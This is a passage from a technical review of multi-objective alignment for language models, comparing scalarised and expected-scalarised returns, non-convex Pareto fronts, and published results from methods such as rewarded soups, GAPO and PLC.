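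*w*·*r*(*y*) + β log π_ref(*y*).

This is a weighted sum of the scores plus an extra term, the logarithm of the answer's probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probabilities, the extra term makes no difference and B never wins. But if the reference model happens to favour B, the paragraph, giving it a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, then B wins at equal weights with β at 0.1, by 0.349 to 0.339.

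Shi and colleagues also decode greedily when they multiply the predictions of several models. Their stated target is the answer with the highest reference probability among those whose weighted reward reaches a threshold. They note that their method doesn't yield a policy for sampling answers, so they couldn't measure its KL divergence directly. The convexity theorems for randomised policies therefore don't cover its output on a single prompt, although averaging over many prompts may still fill most of the gaps.

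A network may also be too small to represent the mixture. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, by Hu, Xian and colleagues, analyses this problem in linear networks where several prediction tasks share one layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, without a trade-off. With fewer units, the tasks compete. When three tasks share a single unit, the achievable set consists of four curved surfaces. A balanced compromise can lie in a valley where these surfaces meet, and then no weights select it, even if it is Pareto-optimal.

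Hu and colleagues also work out when weights can reach the whole front. For a single shared unit, and under mild technical assumptions, the condition is that the signs of the tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. If the predictions point in random directions, the chance of meeting this condition falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows. They fitted 100,000 models with randomly chosen weights to three tasks from a robot-arm dataset that fails the condition. The results clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, leaving much of the centre empty. Two optimisers that don't rely on fixed weights found balanced solutions in the centre.

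One proposed remedy is to keep two networks and choose between them at random for each input. Each expected error is then a weighted average of the two networks' errors, so the set of achievable expected errors becomes convex and weight vectors can select every Pareto-optimal point.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The proofs cover only linear networks that have one shared unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In that setting the tasks conflict only because the network lacks capacity, whereas thoroughness and brevity conflict in a model of any size. A large language model can probably represent a random choice between two answers to one prompt, but a small add-on module would have more difficulty representing the right mixture for every prompt and every weight vector. Zhong and colleagues say their assumption about this is easy to satisfy, but the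 modules in their experiments have only eight general settings per layer component plus one for each quality. A developer who doubts the assumption can randomise outside the network by sending each request to one of two models at random.

Averaging parameters, as in rewarded soups, is not a substitute for choosing between models at random. The average of a thorough copy and a brief copy is a third model, whose scores may differ from the average of theirs. As the mixing proportion changes, the averaged model follows a single curve through the space of policies, and the convexity theorems don't imply that this curve follows the Pareto front. Li and colleagues note that the optimality result for rewarded soups assumes that each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, a condition they consider too restrictive for general decision problems.

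Shi and colleagues point out that parameter averaging works when the copies differ only in a final linear layer, where it has the same effect as multiplying their predictions. They also show how it can fail in an attention layer, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other. An attention layer multiplies two matrices together. Reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged, but averaging the altered layer equally with the original reduces both matrices to zero. Copies trained from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much, but the example shows that two models can behave identically and still have a useless average.

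A coin toss between specialists also can't produce a compromise that neither of them ever gives. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, one model always gives an answer that scores (1, −1) and the other always gives one that scores (−1, 1). Tossing a fair coin between them averages (0, 0), but a third answer would score (0.5, 0.5). If both models were trained without a KL penalty, developers can't recover that answer from the models' probabilities, because both models give it a probability of zero. With a KL penalty, each model keeps some probability on every answer that the reference model could give. Multiplying the two models' probabilities with equal weights then makes the compromise more likely, relative to the two extremes, than it was under the reference model.

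## Does a user judge each answer or the average of many?

The coin toss between the essay A and the single line C has a higher average score than the paragraph B on both qualities, but every answer it produces scores zero on one of them. The third user judges by the lower of the two scores. They should prefer the coin toss if they apply that rule to the average of many answers, and B if they apply it to each answer.

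### Averaging first or last

Let *u* be the user's utility function, *r*(*y*) the reward vector of answer *y*, and E the average over the answers a policy gives. The scalarized expected return (SER) averages the reward vectors and then applies the utility function:

SER = *u*(E[*r*(*y*)]).

The expected scalarized return (ESR) applies the utility function to each answer and then averages the utilities:

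ESR = E[*u*(*r*(*y*))].

For a weighted sum the order doesn't matter, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. For the third user it changes which option they prefer. The coin is worth 0.5 to them under SER, since both average scores are 0.5, but 0 under ESR, since the lower score is 0 every time. B is worth 0.4 under both criteria, so they prefer the coin under SER and B under ESR.

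Roijers and colleagues give a similar example in their survey. An agent chooses between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble leads, with equal probability, to a state that gives a reward of (3, 0) at every later step or to one that gives (0, 3). The safe action leads to a state that always gives (1, 1). The user's utility is the product of the two totals. If each step of delay halves a reward, the gamble totals (3, 0) or (0, 3) and the safe action totals (1, 1). The gamble's average is (1.5, 1.5), so its SER is 2.25, against 1 for the safe action. But the gamble's product is 0 in every episode, so its ESR is 0, while the safe action's is 1.

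Both utility functions reward balance, and averaging first makes unbalanced outcomes look balanced. More generally, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that ESR is never higher than SER when the utility function is concave, meaning that the utility of an average is at least the average of the utilities. The order reverses for a user who prefers extremes. For example, someone who likes a full essay or a single line, but dislikes anything in between, might judge by the higher of the two scores. To that person, the coin is worth 1 under ESR and 0.5 under SER.

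The convexity theorems for linear weights concern average reward vectors, so the coin closes the gap only for users who judge averages. ESR averages one number per answer, and mixing answers can't raise that average above the number for the best answer. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists ESR among the objectives that always have a deterministic optimal policy. For the third user under ESR, that policy is "always give B", which no weights select.

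### Training on weights makes B rarer

A KL penalty keeps some probability on every answer, so a model trained on a weighted sum will still write the paragraph now and then. How often can the right weights make it do so? Suppose again that the reference model gives A, B and C a third each. The closed form for the best policy then gives

π(B) = exp(0.4/β) / [exp(*w*/β) + exp(0.4/β) + exp((1 − *w*)/β)].

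Dividing through by exp(0.4/β) turns this into

π(B) = 1 / [exp((*w* − 0.4)/β) + exp((0.6 − *w*)/β) + 1].

The two exponentials have the same product, exp(0.2/β), whatever the weight. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, and here that happens at *w* = 0.5. Each is then exp(0.1/β), so for every weight

π(B) ≤ 1 / [2 exp(0.1/β) + 1].

The right-hand side is below one third for any positive β. It is about 16% when β is 0.1 and about one in 44,000 when β is 0.01. So every weight vector makes the paragraph less likely than it was before training, and a weaker penalty makes it even less likely.

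This can also happen when the reference model isn't uniform. If it gives B 60% and the other two 20% each, training with β at 0.1 reduces B to 36% or less. If the reference model heavily favours one extreme, though, a weight can help B by suppressing that extreme. For example, if the reference model gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10%, training with β at 1 and all the weight on brevity raises B to 34%.

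Training on the third user's own utility has a very different effect. The developer replaces the weighted sum with the lower of the two scores and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone. A and C now earn 0 and B earns 0.4, so from the uniform reference model

π(B) = exp(0.4/β) / [exp(0.4/β) + 2],

which is about 96% when β is 0.1. The table compares the policies for the third user.

| Policy | Chance of B | Average reward vector | SER | ESR |
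|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 100% | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fair coin between A and C | 0% | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Trained on equal weights, β = 0.1 | 16% | (0.48, 0.48) | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Trained on the lower score, β = 0.1 | 96% | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The last policy has lower average scores than the one above it on both qualities, but a user who needs every answer to be usable would find it about six times better.

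For single answers, ESR is also easier to train on, because each answer gets one number, which any standard algorithm can maximise. SER with a nonlinear utility function has no such number, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that developers lack an unbiased way to estimate its gradient from samples. The bias appears in the running example if a developer estimates the coin's SER from two sampled answers. Half the time, both answers are of the same kind and the lower average score is 0. Otherwise, there is one of each and the lower average is 0.5. The estimate therefore averages 0.25, although the true value is 0.5.

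### A sentence, an answer, a conversation or a year

In current practice, the unit judged is usually a whole answer. Lee and colleagues describe the standard set-up, in which the model receives a reward only when the response is complete, and developers then average the rewards over prompts and responses. If the utility is a weighted sum, it doesn't matter whose average this is. With any other utility function it does, because the prompts come from many people. The average can be good even if one person received only essays and another only single lines.

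Roijers and colleagues suggest SER when the same user relies on a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and ESR when the policy runs only a few times or serves a different person each time. In their medical example, a policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next little relief with few side effects, may have excellent averages while treating both patients badly. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) shows that the choice can depend on a regulation rather than on the task. If a city limits a power plant's emissions over a whole year, a clean day can offset a dirty one, so SER fits. If the city fines the plant for each day above the limit, ESR fits better. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) gives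 the example of a commuter who drives because it is quicker on average, and accepts that an accident will occasionally make the trip much slower.

Users of a language model can fall anywhere on this range:

- Someone asking how much of a medicine to give a child may judge every sentence, since a clear sentence elsewhere doesn't make up for a confusing one about the dose.
- The reader in the lift judges one answer. They will be out of the lift before a better one could compensate.
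- A student working through a topic may judge the conversation. An essay followed by a one-line summary could suit them better than two middling paragraphs.
- A shop that generates thousands of product descriptions may care mostly about the year's averages, such as total length and the share of customers who come back with questions.

The student's case lies between the two criteria, and the result depends on the length of the conversation. Suppose the third user applies their rule to the average scores of *n* answers, and the model tosses the coin afresh for each one. With two answers the expected utility is 0.25, as in the sampling example. It rises to 0.38 with ten answers, first exceeds B's 0.4 with sixteen, and reaches 0.46 with a hundred. So even a user who is content with averages may need a fairly long conversation before random variation serves them better than a paragraph every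 time.

Sometimes a user judges a set of drafts and keeps the best one. For this case, GX-Chen and colleagues propose a training objective for developers who are unsure which reward function applies. It samples several answers, takes the best score under each possible reward function, and averages those scores over the reward functions. If the reward functions are equally likely and each gives 1 to a different answer and 0 to all others, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over those answers, provided it samples at least two drafts. If a developer can't tell the exam candidate from the phone reader, offering two drafts, each equally likely to be A or C, gives either user the answer they want three times out of four, but the third user will have no use for either draft.

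There is little direct evidence on whether people judge an assistant by each answer or by the average of many. The closest is *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), a user study in which one condition showed participants ten responses to the same prompt. Some of them treated agreement between the responses as a sign that the model was accurate, and one said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust. Another liked that the system could rephrase things and bring up lesser-known facts. These remarks suggest that people notice variation and sometimes draw conclusions about reliability from it. But they mostly concern whether the answers agree on the facts, and answers that do can still differ greatly in length. The participants also saw the responses side by side, whereas users normally see only one. The study doesn't establish whether, to a user,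 an answer that is too long makes up for an earlier one that was too short.

### When several timescales matter at once

Mertens and colleagues argue that a problem with a nonlinear utility function may need more than one criterion. Besides SER and ESR, they consider a third, returns of scalarised rewards, which applies the utility function at every step and adds up the results. It suits a car that hits obstacles, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light bumps are less dangerous than one crash. A company may need two criteria, because it wants a low average time per order to keep its costs down, but a few customers who wait very long may damage its reputation. Radiation therapy may also need two, because doctors spread it over many sessions to spare the surrounding organs, but the total dose must still kill the tumour.

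In an experiment by Mertens and colleagues, three employees of a small firm share three daily tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. The employees have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, which are the shares of the exposure they avoid. The most toxic task therefore gives the most skilled employee a daily dose of 17.5 and the least skilled a dose of 56, plus random noise. A schedule lasts 30 days. One utility function drops steeply when an employee's daily dose passes 25, and another drops more gradually around a monthly total of 400. They trained one agent for each criterion (daily, monthly and long-run) and a fourth on the product of the three utilities.

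The four agents behaved differently:

- The per-day agent kept employees on the tasks that matched their skill.
- The ESR agent rotated them so that each ended the month near 400, which sometimes meant exceeding the daily limit.
- The SER agent protected the two more skilled employees by rotating them and let the least skilled one take far more exposure.
- The combined agent gave the least skilled employee the hardest task even more often than the SER agent did.

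Mertens and colleagues conclude that the firm can't keep everyone safe on every timescale without more employees or better protection. An employer who looked only at the per-day or ESR schedule might have missed this.

The three employees indeed cannot all stay within the monthly limit. Shared equally, the exposure would come to about 406 each before noise. It is less clear that the schedules show what each criterion implies. By the paper's own monthly formula, ignoring noise, three equal totals of 406 score about 1.4 out of a possible 3. Giving the least skilled employee the hardest task every day scores almost 2, because the other two are then well below the limit. This is true for both ESR and SER, which are nearly the same when there is little noise. The ESR agent's even-handed schedule was therefore probably not the best one for its criterion. Likewise, matching tasks to skill scores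 about 10.9 on the combined product, against 7.9 for always giving the least skilled employee the hardest task. Each agent used a different learning algorithm, which may explain part of the contrast. Mertens and colleagues offer the experiment as an illustration, and their examples of customers and patients make a more convincing case for several timescales.

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, provide a formula that covers two of the timescales:

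*G*(E[*F*(*r*)]).

*F* applies to each episode and *G* to the averages. If *F* leaves the rewards unchanged, the result is SER, and if *G* is a plain sum, the result is ESR. A firm that uses an assistant to write to its clients could use *F* to require that each letter be usable and *G* to balance average quality and average cost. Kim and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. Under ESR the taxi served both groups in every episode. Under SER it served only one group per episode, chosen at random. Intermediate settings mixed the two patterns. In a second environment with three objectives, the SER policy's returns were higher on average but varied widely between episodes, while the ESR policy's were lower but steadier.

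### Remembering what the user has already had

ESR is easy to train on when the user judges each answer separately. It is harder when the user judges a whole conversation, because the best next answer depends on the earlier ones. If the student judges the whole conversation, the best answer after an essay is a single line, and vice versa. A model that alternates between the two reaches an average of (0.5, 0.5) after two answers, while a model that chooses by flipping the coin would do so only by chance.

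Peng and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a user whose utility is the product of two total rewards. The agent can earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0) from now on. If only future rewards count, (1, 1) is better, because its product is 1 and the product of (10, 0) is 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), choosing (10, 0) brings the totals to (10, 10), with a product of 100, while choosing (1, 1) brings them to (1, 11), with a product of 11. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose wrongly here because it relies on the Bellman equation, which values a situation by its future rewards alone.

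Their solution is to make the accumulated reward part of the situation. Let *V*(*s*, *R*, *t*) be the best expected utility from state *s*, with total reward *R* so far and *t* steps left. When no steps are left, it is simply the utility of *R*. Without discounting, the earlier values follow from

*V*(*s*, *R*, *t*) = max over actions *a* of E[*V*(*s*′, *R* + *r*(*s*, *a*), *t* − 1)],

where *s*′ is the next state. The agent works backwards from the end, as in ordinary planning, but it has to do so for every possible total. Peng and colleagues make this manageable by rounding the totals to a grid, and they prove that a fine enough grid gives a nearly optimal policy if the utility function is smooth. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so the method suits two or three qualities better than ten.

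They tested the new method on another simulated taxi, this time with two to five queues of passengers. When the goal was a balanced product of the rides given to each queue, equal linear weights scored zero with any number of queues, while the new method scored 7.6 with two queues and 2.3 with five. When utility was the lowest total, which is the third user's rule, the new method scored 3.0 with two queues, but a simpler method that followed a specialist policy for each queue in turn scored 4.1. With five queues, the simpler method scored zero and the new method scored 1.7. These runs used a much coarser grid than the proof requires, which may explain why the new method lost with two queues.

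SER creates a different difficulty in tasks with several steps, because the best action can depend on what happens in other runs. Ding and colleagues study a delivery task in which the agent must be as fast as possible while succeeding in at least 88% of runs. Whether a risky shortcut is acceptable on the return trip depends on how often the outward trip fails. An agent that has just arrived safely can't work out that failure rate from its own run.

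### Choosing a policy for users who judge each answer

If a developer lets users choose from a Pareto front of average reward vectors, and the model may randomise, B is not among the choices. Users who judge by ESR would then never see the policy they want. To include it, the developer has to compare the whole distribution of reward vectors that each policy produces.

Hayes and colleagues propose doing this with stochastic dominance, an idea from economics and finance, and call the undominated policies the ESR set. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a closely related definition. One policy dominates another if the two produce different distributions and the first has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that never falls when a score rises. A policy that no other policy dominates is distributionally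 Pareto-optimal. "Always give B" qualifies because it is the only best policy for someone who judges each answer by its lower score. The coin, "always give A" and "always give C" also qualify. Cai and colleagues prove that every ordinary Pareto-optimal policy is also distributionally Pareto-optimal, so the new definition can only add policies to the set.

The set can be very large, and their method samples it. It generates varied utility functions using neural networks whose outputs can't fall when a score rises. It then trains one policy for each function, with the accumulated reward as an extra input. Cai and colleagues compared 20 such policies with 20 from each of several existing methods on five benchmarks. In one test, they drew 100 random constraints on the returns and recorded the highest probability with which any policy in the set satisfied each one. The new method came first or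 tied for first on all five benchmarks. On a simulated hopping robot, its probabilities averaged 0.76, against 0.47 for the next best method. In a second test, which rewarded high averages and low variation, it came first on three of the five benchmarks.

If a language model gives single answers, its developer could apply the same idea without tracking rewards over time. The developer would train policies on several per-answer utility functions and offer users the results. A weight slider would no longer be enough to choose between these policies, because the third user and someone who likes only the extremes may both consider the two qualities equally important.

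## What do measured trade-off fronts of language models look like?

If a model can represent every random mixture of answers, its front of average scores is convex, so for each point on the front there are weights that select it. Real models only approximate such mixtures, and several recent papers attribute poor results from fixed weights to the shape of the front. Readers can check part of this claim against published scores, because testing for a dent in the front takes only three measured points.

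### The chord test

Suppose a developer has trained three models and measured their average thoroughness *x* and brevity *y*. Number them 1, 2 and 3 in order of thoroughness. The chord is the straight line from the first point to the third. At the second model's thoroughness, its height is

*y*₁ + *t* × (*y*₃ − *y*₁), where *t* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (*x*₃ − *x*₁).

The gap is *y*₂ minus this height. If it is positive, the front bulges outwards at the second model. If it is negative, the second model either sits in a dent or is off the front because another model dominates it. A front that bulges between two distant points can still have small dents between closer ones, so the developer should also test neighbouring points.

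The gap comes from a limited number of answers, so it has a sampling error. Let *m* be the slope of the chord, give each answer the single score *y* − *mx*, and let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the variances of that score for the three models. With *n* independent answers per model, the standard error of the gap is roughly

√([V₂ + (1 − *t*)² V₁ + *t*² V₃] / *n*).

In the earlier example with a KL penalty, the model trained at a weight of 0.55 fell 0.0026 below the chord between its neighbours. With 1,000 answers per model, the standard error is also 0.0026, so the developer couldn't tell the dip from sampling noise. The dip would reach two standard errors only with nearly 4,000 answers per model. The developer should also repeat the training, because the standard error covers only variation in the sampled answers, and training the same model again can give a different result.

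Many papers summarise a front by its hypervolume instead. With two scores, this is the area that the measured points dominate above a chosen corner. Hypervolume is a poor guide to a front's shape. If the corner is (0, 0), the essay A and the single line C dominate no area, because they lie on the axes, and the paragraph B contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Replacing B with a paragraph at (0.45, 0.45) would raise the hypervolume to 0.20, but the new point would still lie in a dent. Replacing B with a paragraph at (0.9, 0.18) would give only 0.16, although that point lies above the chord.

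Percentage gains in hypervolume also depend on the corner. Moving B from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.45) increases the hypervolume by 27% when it is measured from the corner (0, 0), but by 1.3% when it is measured from (−1, −1). If every point of one front is dominated by some point of another, the second front's hypervolume is at least as large as the first's, but a larger hypervolume doesn't prove that one front dominates the other.

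### Fronts from rewarded soups onwards

Early work used fronts mainly to compare methods. The averaged models of rewarded soups (2023) can trace the Pareto front only if they lie on or above the chord between the two specialist models, because choosing between the specialists at random already reaches that chord. MODPO, or multi-objective direct preference optimisation (2024), learns from pairs of better and worse answers but needs a new model for every weight vector. Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding avoids this extra training by multiplying the specialists' predictions.

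In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) used a method that needs no training. For each quality, they wrote one prompt that encourages it and one that discourages it, and steered the model by the contrast between its predictions under the two. They plotted fronts for helpfulness against harmlessness and for helpfulness against humour, using the small models Phi-2 and Llama-2-7b. Adding the contrast to models that others' methods had trained or merged moved those models' fronts outwards, so the earlier fronts had fallen short of what the models could do.

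Two later papers report enough numbers for a chord test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, or GAPO, 2025) trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. Tan, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Compromise*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same pair, and on humour against helpfulness, at six weightings from 0.1 to 0.9. Both teams also trained a specialist for each reward. The table shows how far the compromise models lie above or below the chord between the specialists. MGDA and GAPO balance the two objectives' gradients during training, RiC puts the desired rewards in the prompt, and PLC is Tan and colleagues' own method.

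| Model and scorer | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Height of chord | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, reward models | MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | −8.5 | +14.5 |
| Mistral-7B, reward models | GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | −8.7 | +16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward models | RiC | 1.42 | −0.10 | −0.72 | +0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward models | GAPO | 1.72 | −0.33 | −1.03 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | Rewarded soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 8.66 | −0.33 |
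| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | RiC | 4.41 | 8.56 | 8.62 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 8.54 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 8.48 | +0.80 |

The Mistral front bulges far beyond the chord, the straight line between the helpfulness specialist and the harmlessness specialist. The helpfulness specialist scores −11.77 on harmlessness, and the harmlessness specialist scores −7.21 on helpfulness. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss would average about (1.2, 0.6), which is worse on both qualities than the model before this training, at (2.33, 1.78). The GAPO model has a higher weighted sum than either specialist at any helpfulness weight between 0.26 and 0.91. The bulge also appears in the share of harmless answers, so it doesn't depend on the reward model's scale. GAPO reaches 84% on that measure, while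 the chord is at 46%.

The Llama gaps are smaller, but sampling error probably doesn't explain them. Going by the spread that Tan and colleagues report, 400 test prompts would be enough to put GAPO's gap of 0.70 more than three standard errors above zero. (They seem to have swapped the labels of their two specialists, because the one labelled as helpful scores higher on harmlessness. The table goes by the scores.)

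Under the DeepSeek judge, rewarded soups and RiC fall below the chord, but this isn't evidence of a dent in the front, because GAPO and PLC beat both methods on helpfulness and harmlessness. The two qualities also conflict much less under the judge's scores than under the reward models' scores. PLC scores higher on harmlessness than the harmlessness specialist and almost matches the helpfulness specialist on helpfulness.

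One set of scores in the same paper may contain a dent. Tan and colleagues varied a PLC setting called the temperature while training for humour and helpfulness. Three of the models scored (0.97, 1.71), (1.46, 0.92) and (1.69, 0.83), with humour listed first. None dominates another, and the middle one lies 0.19 below the chord between the other two. But the total printed for the third model is 0.2 higher than the sum of its two scores, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. If the third model's helpfulness was 1.03, it dominates the middle model and there is no dent.

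### Do fixed weights "provably" fail?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that linear weighting with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". That is correct, as answer B illustrates, but it matters here only if the fronts of language models are non-convex. Lu and colleagues argue that they are, because average scores depend on a model's parameters in a highly non-linear, non-convex way, but they don't test this.

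The argument doesn't prove that the front has a dent. For example, a model with one parameter θ could write the essay A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and the single line C otherwise. Each average score is then an S-shaped function of θ, which is neither convex nor concave, but the achievable averages form a straight line from A's scores to C's.

Their experiments point to a different problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared dynamic weights with three fixed weightings. In the most favourable cases, the dynamic run was more accurate, shorter and clearer all at once. But a result that is better on every quality also has a higher weighted sum, whatever the weights. If the dynamic run dominates the fixed-weight run, then the fixed-weight run failed to maximise its own target. A dent can't cause this, because it hides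 only answers whose weighted sum is below the maximum. (The match between reward and measurement is loose here, since the conciseness reward compares an answer with the average length of earlier ones, while the results give the number of tokens.)

Their gradient-based version starts with equal weights and updates them at every step:

new *w*ᵢ ∝ old *w*ᵢ × exp(η*I*ᵢ/μ),

where η and μ control the speed of change. *I*ᵢ is the inner product of quality *i*'s gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises its score fastest, with the sum of all the gradients. A quality gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also helps the others. In one run, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. A useful control would be a run with fixed weights at those final values, but all three fixed weightings gave conciseness at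 least 0.25. The method also takes no preferences from the user, so it delivers a single compromise.

Lu and colleagues trained fixed-weight models twice, once for this method and once for a second method that used a constant learning rate and ordinary limits on update size. The table shows both sets beside the gradient-based result. GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO are reinforcement-learning algorithms.

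| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed, first set | 0.830–0.836 | 831–861 | 0.948–0.960 |
| GRPO | Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| GRPO | Fixed, second set | 0.832–0.837 | 650–701 | 0.935–0.970 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed, first set | 0.755–0.764 | 1,336–1,375 | 0.825–0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient-based | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed, second set | 0.778–0.798 | 676–872 | 0.977–0.994 |
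| RLOO | Fixed, first set | 0.815–0.830 | 824–1,100 | 0.905–0.940 |
| RLOO | Gradient-based | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |
| RLOO | Fixed, second set | 0.820–0.830 | 565–720 | 0.940–0.967 |

The gradient-based method looks clearly better than the first set but loses most of its advantage against the second. With GRPO, one fixed weighting reached an accuracy of 0.837 with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as the dynamic result. With REINFORCE, fixed weights gave much shorter and clearer answers at slightly lower accuracy. The training settings therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether the weights change.

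Each figure in the table is an average over the undominated checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that make up this paper's "fronts". These fronts show how a model changed as it trained, and their shape may not resemble the front that a user could explore by changing the weights.

The second method keeps the weights that a person has chosen and multiplies the whole weighted sum by

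0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV),

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint adds. A common factor changes the size of the updates but not the exchange rate between qualities. Standard GRPO also divides the rewards by their spread, which would cancel the factor entirely. If Lu and colleagues kept that step, chance explains the differences between their GRPO runs. Across the three algorithms, this method beat fixed weights on all three measures in four of nine comparisons.

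Lu and colleagues acknowledge that both methods bring limited gains when objectives really conflict, as they found with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shortening answers reduced accuracy. The shape of the front would matter most in such cases. In some of their other tests, clarity quickly approached its maximum and the plotted front shrank to a single point, so no trade-off on it could be out of a weight vector's reach.

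Tan and colleagues argue that training with conflicting objectives stalls before it reaches the front, an explanation that fits this evidence better. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), reduces the penalty for a decline in one quality if the others improve enough. Their analysis takes the weighted sum as the goal, so PLC is a different way of optimising the same objective. When they removed the lenient rule, rewards levelled off lower, which supports their explanation. They also report a hypervolume about 32% higher than RiC's on one dataset, but that increase could come from filling a dent in the front or from moving the whole front outwards.

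### Balancing gradients instead of rewards

Multiple-gradient descent (MGDA in the earlier table) computes a gradient for each score and finds their shortest weighted average. If this average isn't zero, a small step along it improves every score. If it is zero, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves all scores. Li and colleagues note that every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but other models can be too.

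A method such as MGDA could in principle stop in a dent. Training with fixed weights can't stay there, because the weighted sum is lowest along the front at the bottom of the dent, and a small disturbance sends training towards one end. But MGDA has no input for preferences, so a user couldn't ask for a particular point in the dent.

GAPO rescales the gradients before balancing them, so that an objective with a small gradient doesn't dominate the result. A variant called P-GAPO scales every gradient to the same length, multiplies each by the user's weight and adds them up. At a Pareto-stationary point with two qualities, the gradients point in opposite directions, provided neither is zero. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore leave a net push of 0.6 towards the first quality. With exact gradients, the model would drift towards the first specialist until training ended, instead of settling in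 the middle of the front. But at equal weights, the pushes cancel everywhere on the front. The points that Li and colleagues measured must then depend partly on when training stopped.

Li and colleagues trained P-GAPO at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It mostly did better than fixed weights at 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. The P-GAPO and fixed-weight fronts both completely dominated the one from rewarded soups. Li and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues' work on small linear networks to explain why weighted sums fall short, but their own scores show a bulge where that theory would predict a gap.

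PAMA, the method introduced in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025), is designed to avoid computing a separate gradient for each objective over billions of parameters. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected, and sets negative ones to zero. In the simplified form analysed in the paper, the solution for each action is its smallest advantage across the objectives, so the model learns only from actions that help on every objective. This resembles the third user's rule, but it applies to improvements during training rather than to the final scores.

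They tested PAMA on GPT-2 with film reviews, rewarding positive sentiment and length. Averaged over eight trials, it scored higher on both than a fixed weighted sum. Since a long review can easily be positive, the gap again looks like a failure of fixed-weight training rather than a dent in the front. PAMA may not transfer well to other tasks. Lu and colleagues rebuilt it for their mathematics task because the code wasn't public. Accuracy was only 0.34 to 0.38, and answers ran close to the 2,048-token limit.

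### The choices for a single prompt

All of these results average over many prompts, which smooths out dents that a user with a single prompt would still meet.

Trade-offs vary by prompt, though the clearest measurement comes from image generation. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest achievable score differed from prompt to prompt. They therefore built a separate front for each prompt by comparing its candidate images in pairs and keeping the undominated ones. After training with their method, 48% of images beat the original model's on both rewards in a set of two, but only 17% did so on all rewards in a set of four.

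For text, Fu and colleagues found correlations of −0.51 and −0.61 between the helpfulness and harmlessness of Phi-2's answers on two datasets. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they don't measure how much conflict any one user faces. If a dangerous question gets a harmless but useless refusal and an awkward one gets a useful but slightly risky answer, pooling them produces a negative correlation even if each question had only one possible answer. The conflicts that Tsoi and Dönmez counted within pairs of answers are more informative, but detecting a dent in the front takes three answers.

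None of these measurements counts unsupported answers per prompt. A developer could do so by sampling 50 answers to a prompt, scoring them, discarding the dominated ones and applying the chord test to the rest. With more than two scores, the developer can solve a small optimisation problem for each remaining answer *y*: choose the weights *w* that make

δ = min over other answers *y*′ of *w*·(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))

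as large as possible. If the largest δ is negative, no weights select *y*, and its size measures the depth of the dent. For B it is −0.1.

The count needs a baseline, because random scatter also produces dents. If 50 answers each had two independent, uniformly distributed scores, about 4.5 answers would be undominated on average, and about one of these would be unsupported. Many such dents would be shallow, and scorer errors could create or hide them. The developer should therefore use more than one scorer and report the depths of the dents along with the count.

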